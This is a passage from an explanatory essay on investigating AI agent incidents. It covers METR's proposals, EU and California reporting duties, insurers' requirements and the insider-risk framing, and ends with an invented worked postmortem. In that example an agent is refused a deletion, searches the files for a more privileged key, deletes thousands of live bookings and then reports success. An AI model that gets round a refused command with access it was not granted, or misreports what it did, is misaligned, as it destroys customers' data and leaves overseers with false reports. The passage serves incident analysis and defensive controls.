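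Ezell and colleagues' framework has no separate category for supervision or for the organization. It draws on methods such as aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has a level for each, as well as for unsafe acts and the conditions that made them likely. The framework does list excessive tool access, which covers Fernhill's key, but nothing on its lists fits the unread mailbox, the nine-day-old backup or the managers who let the trial start without a review. An investigator who filled in only its three categories could explain the agent's part in the failure well but give a poor account of the company's.

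Adding questions about supervision and organization to the form would be sensible. This is a judgment, but the Scandinavian railway reports suggest that investigators seldom examine these factors unless asked.

### METR's questions about motives

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

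Some of METR's questions concern the misbehaviour itself, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. Investigators would also ask whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The remaining questions concern causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with the cause.

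To answer these questions, outsiders would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. A more thorough test would remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This work could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts first.

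METR wants to know what "motives" drove the agent and how training and deployment conditions produced them. Investigators would look at safeguards and could interview employees, so they could learn something about the organization. But METR's questions cover safeguards mainly as part of the agent's circumstances. In The Decoder's summary, the questions don't cover why a safeguard was missing, who accepted the risk or what happened to earlier warnings. METR's inquiry at OpenAI had the same limit, and so does the catalogue in which METR grades only the agents' conduct.

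This doesn't mean METR thinks controls are unimportant. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites METR's Frontier Risk Report to support the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Apollo, which tests AI models, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the idea because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator. Still, someone with that access could ask an on-call engineer why a suspicious run continued.

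Four more questions would fill most of the gap in METR's list:

- Which control should have stopped each step, and why didn't it?
- Who had accepted that risk, and what did they know at the time?
- Who saw earlier signs, and whom did they tell?
- Which planned changes would still work if the model behaved the same way again?

The support for adding them comes from judgment and a few cases. Société Générale asked its inspectors about control failures and got a long list, while the Swedish hospital asked for a routine.

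Investigators also need to be careful when attributing motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's incidents show that the benign explanation can be wrong too. A postmortem should therefore present any motive as a hypothesis, along with a test that could count against it.

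Preparing for an outside review can help before the reviewers find anything. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. This is only one case, but the benefit came from having to hand over complete records, which a small company could also do for a customer or an insurer.

### What laws and insurers ask for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A code of practice sets out what this involves. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, from 2025, which asked for the chain of events and "a root cause analysis" describing the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". A missing safeguard could count as such a factor, but the draft wording starts from what the AI system produced,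 and a company could easily examine only those outputs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires less information about causes. As signed, it calls for reports that give the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list does not include a root cause or a corrective action.

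Both sets of duties apply to developers of very capable models. Fernhill only uses another developer's model to manage campsite bookings, so it would probably have nothing to report under either.

The organization's insurer may be more demanding. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that industry bodies write standard incident templates. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled records of medical malpractice claims to improve practices and, they say, helped to reduce deaths sharply. Several of them work for insurers, which would gain from a larger market for AI cover.

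A company that fears losing its claim has a reason to blame the agent and keep quiet about its backups. Trout and colleagues want governments to clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. They also propose an anonymous reporting database at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, where a company could describe its own mistakes at less risk.

### Treating the agent as an insider

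Describing an agent in terms made for people can also prompt a company to control it better. On October 10, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued on X that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes his reasoning that an insider has access to important systems and can do damage without being malicious, because any capable actor can make a mistake or be compromised by an attacker.

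Companies already manage powerful insiders by verifying their identity, limiting their privileges, logging what they do and setting boundaries. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wants the same for AI models, with controls outside the model and an authorized person always able to stop it mid-task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). He also said that no model should check its own work and that companies should not rely only on assurances from model makers.

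"Insider" and "rogue" both compare software to a person, but they lead people to ask different questions. Calling the agent an insider leads people to ask who let it in and what they allowed it to do. Fernhill would be unlikely to give a temporary clerk a key to the live database on the first morning, or to let the clerk delete a summer's bookings without a second person's approval. Managers who thought of the agent this way might have noticed the exposed key and the missing approval before the trial began. They would have been less likely to think of the backup, which has little to do with who is using the system.

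The comparison between agents and human insiders has weaknesses. Insider controls work partly because people fear dismissal and need time to do damage, while the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds. An employee's good record is some reason to trust them with more, but an agent's record may be a weaker reason because a developer can replace the model behind it overnight. And companies often manage human insiders badly. Barings knew from its own audit that Leeson should not run both the front and back offices, but let him continue.

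Nadella's advice accounts for some of the differences. He wrote that companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). He therefore called transparent reasoning "non-negotiable", but added that it isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. The individual controls have a long record in computer security. But nobody has shown that managers choose better controls after hearing the word "insider", so that part of the argument rests on judgment. Microsoft, which Nadella runs, also has a commercial interest here, because it sells software for managing identities and permissions.

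### Which advice has evidence behind it

| Recommendation | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Include the company's own controls in the investigators' instructions | Judgment, with some support from bank and hospital inquiries |
| Begin with a mechanical timeline that includes refused commands | Judgment |
| Leave out "went rogue" and "confessed" | Judgment; experiments found small, uneven effects on blame and did not test what investigators find |
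| State what the agent was trying to do, and test it | Evidence from Anthropic's and UK AISI's reruns |
| Use the agent's own explanation only as a lead | Evidence that such explanations are often wrong |
| Remove one suspected cause at a time and run the task again | Evidence from Wang and colleagues' replications, though several causes can overlap |
| Prefer fixes that work even if the model disobeys | Evidence from the same replications, in which repeating a rule helped very little |
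| Have different people investigate the incident and judge the staff | Judgment, supported by experiments on hindsight |
| Require at least one change from the company itself | Judgment, following Woods and Cook |

The advice about moral words has the weakest support in the table, but it is still reasonable because such words add no facts. A manager with only one afternoon should look for access keys that still work before editing the postmortem's wording.

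### Fernhill's postmortem from start to finish

Fernhill's incident can illustrate how these steps fit together. The company, the accounts and the test results are invented, so the example is not evidence that the method works.

Fernhill first revokes the key and saves the log. An investigator who had no part in the trial then writes a timeline without guessing at anybody's reasons:

1. **Tuesday, 10:02.** An engineer asks the agent to clear old records from the test copy.
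2. **10:04.** The agent's delete command fails because its login does not allow deletion.
3. **10:05.** The agent writes that it needs a login with more rights, and searches the project's files.
4. **10:06.** It finds a key and repeats the command. The live database accepts it and deletes 4,180 summer bookings.
5. **10:07.** An alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. The agent reports that it has cleared the old records.
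6. **Friday, 16:30.** A family arrives at a campsite that has no record of them.

For each step, the investigator asks which control should have prevented it, detected it or made it reversible, and looks for answers in the log and from staff. The engineer explains that the key went into the file in March, when managers wanted the trial running before the summer. The mailbox belonged to someone who had left. A colleague mentions that the agent had worked around refused commands before, and that everyone was pleased because it finished the job. No rule required anyone to review what the agent could read.

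Next come the questions about the agent. Perhaps it used the key because it thought the database was a test copy. Perhaps it would have used any key that worked. The investigator rebuilds the task with made-up data and runs it 20 times in each version:

| Change to the rebuilt task | Runs that deleted the "live" bookings |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 |
| The key carries the label "live bookings" | 11 of 20 |
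| The system prompt tells the agent to stop and ask after a refusal | 3 of 20 |
| Nobody has left a key in the files | 0 of 20, but the agent searched for one in 13 |

The label made almost no difference, so a mistake about the database probably wasn't the main reason. The instruction helped a good deal, reducing deletions from 12 to 3. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But three deletions in 20 runs are still far too many for a company to rely on the instruction. Removing the key prevented every deletion in these runs but didn't change the agent's habit of searching.

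Fernhill could now publish any of three accounts. The moral one reads:

> Our AI agent went rogue on Tuesday. It defied its limits, stole a key and destroyed our customers' summer bookings, then told us everything was fine. It has since confessed. We have ordered it never to touch live data again and complained to the company that made it.

The mechanical one is calmer and just as short:

> On Tuesday a misconfigured key allowed a delete command to reach our live database. We have revoked the key and restored the bookings from a nine-day-old backup. Backups now run every hour.

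The combined account uses mechanical wording for the events and goal wording for the agent's conduct:

> On Tuesday an AI agent was clearing old records from our test copy. When its login did not allow deletion, it searched for another and found a key to our live database in a file where we had left it. It used the key without requesting approval, and none of our controls required it to. The live database accepted the command from our test server and deleted every summer booking. Our alert went to a mailbox that nobody read, so we learned of the loss from a customer three days later. Our newest backup was nine days old when the bookings were deleted. In later tests the agent usually used the key even when we had labelled it as live. We had started the trial without checking what the agent could read.

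The combined account is much longer than the other two, so it has room to include more regardless of its wording. A long mechanical account could also list every failed control, and Crane's angry post about PocketOS named several. The table therefore compares only these three texts, not the three kinds of wording in general.

| Finding | Moral | Mechanical | Combined | Corrective action in the combined version |
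|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a powerful key | Only as a theft | Yes | Yes | Revoke the key and keep live keys out of files that agents can read |
| The live database accepted commands from the test server | No | No | Yes | Block the connection |
| Nobody had to approve the deletion | No | No | Yes | Make the database refuse bulk deletions without a second person's approval |
| Nobody read the alert | No | No | Yes | Send alerts to whoever is on call, and test them monthly |
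| The backup was nine days old | No | Yes | Yes | Back up every hour and practise restoring |
| The agent looked for another key after a refusal | Suggested by "defied" | No | Yes | Pause the task after a refused deletion, tell the developer, and test other models |
| Nobody reviewed the agent's access before the trial | No | No | Yes | Require a review before any agent starts work |

The moral account leads Fernhill to give the agent an order, which is a weak measure, and to complain to its developer, which leaves the remedy to somebody else. The mechanical account leads it to revoke the key and back up more often. These are stronger measures, so if Fernhill had to choose between the short versions, it should choose the mechanical one. But its next agent might still find another key, and the live database would still accept the command.

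Each action in the combined account needs an owner, a date and a check, because the manuals that Lundberg and colleagues studied were weakest on following up remedies. For the first check, Fernhill can rerun the original task on the repaired test system. The delete command should fail, the task should pause, and the on-call person's phone should ring. If the agent starts searching for a key before the pause takes effect, Fernhill will have found a fault in its new control without losing any bookings.
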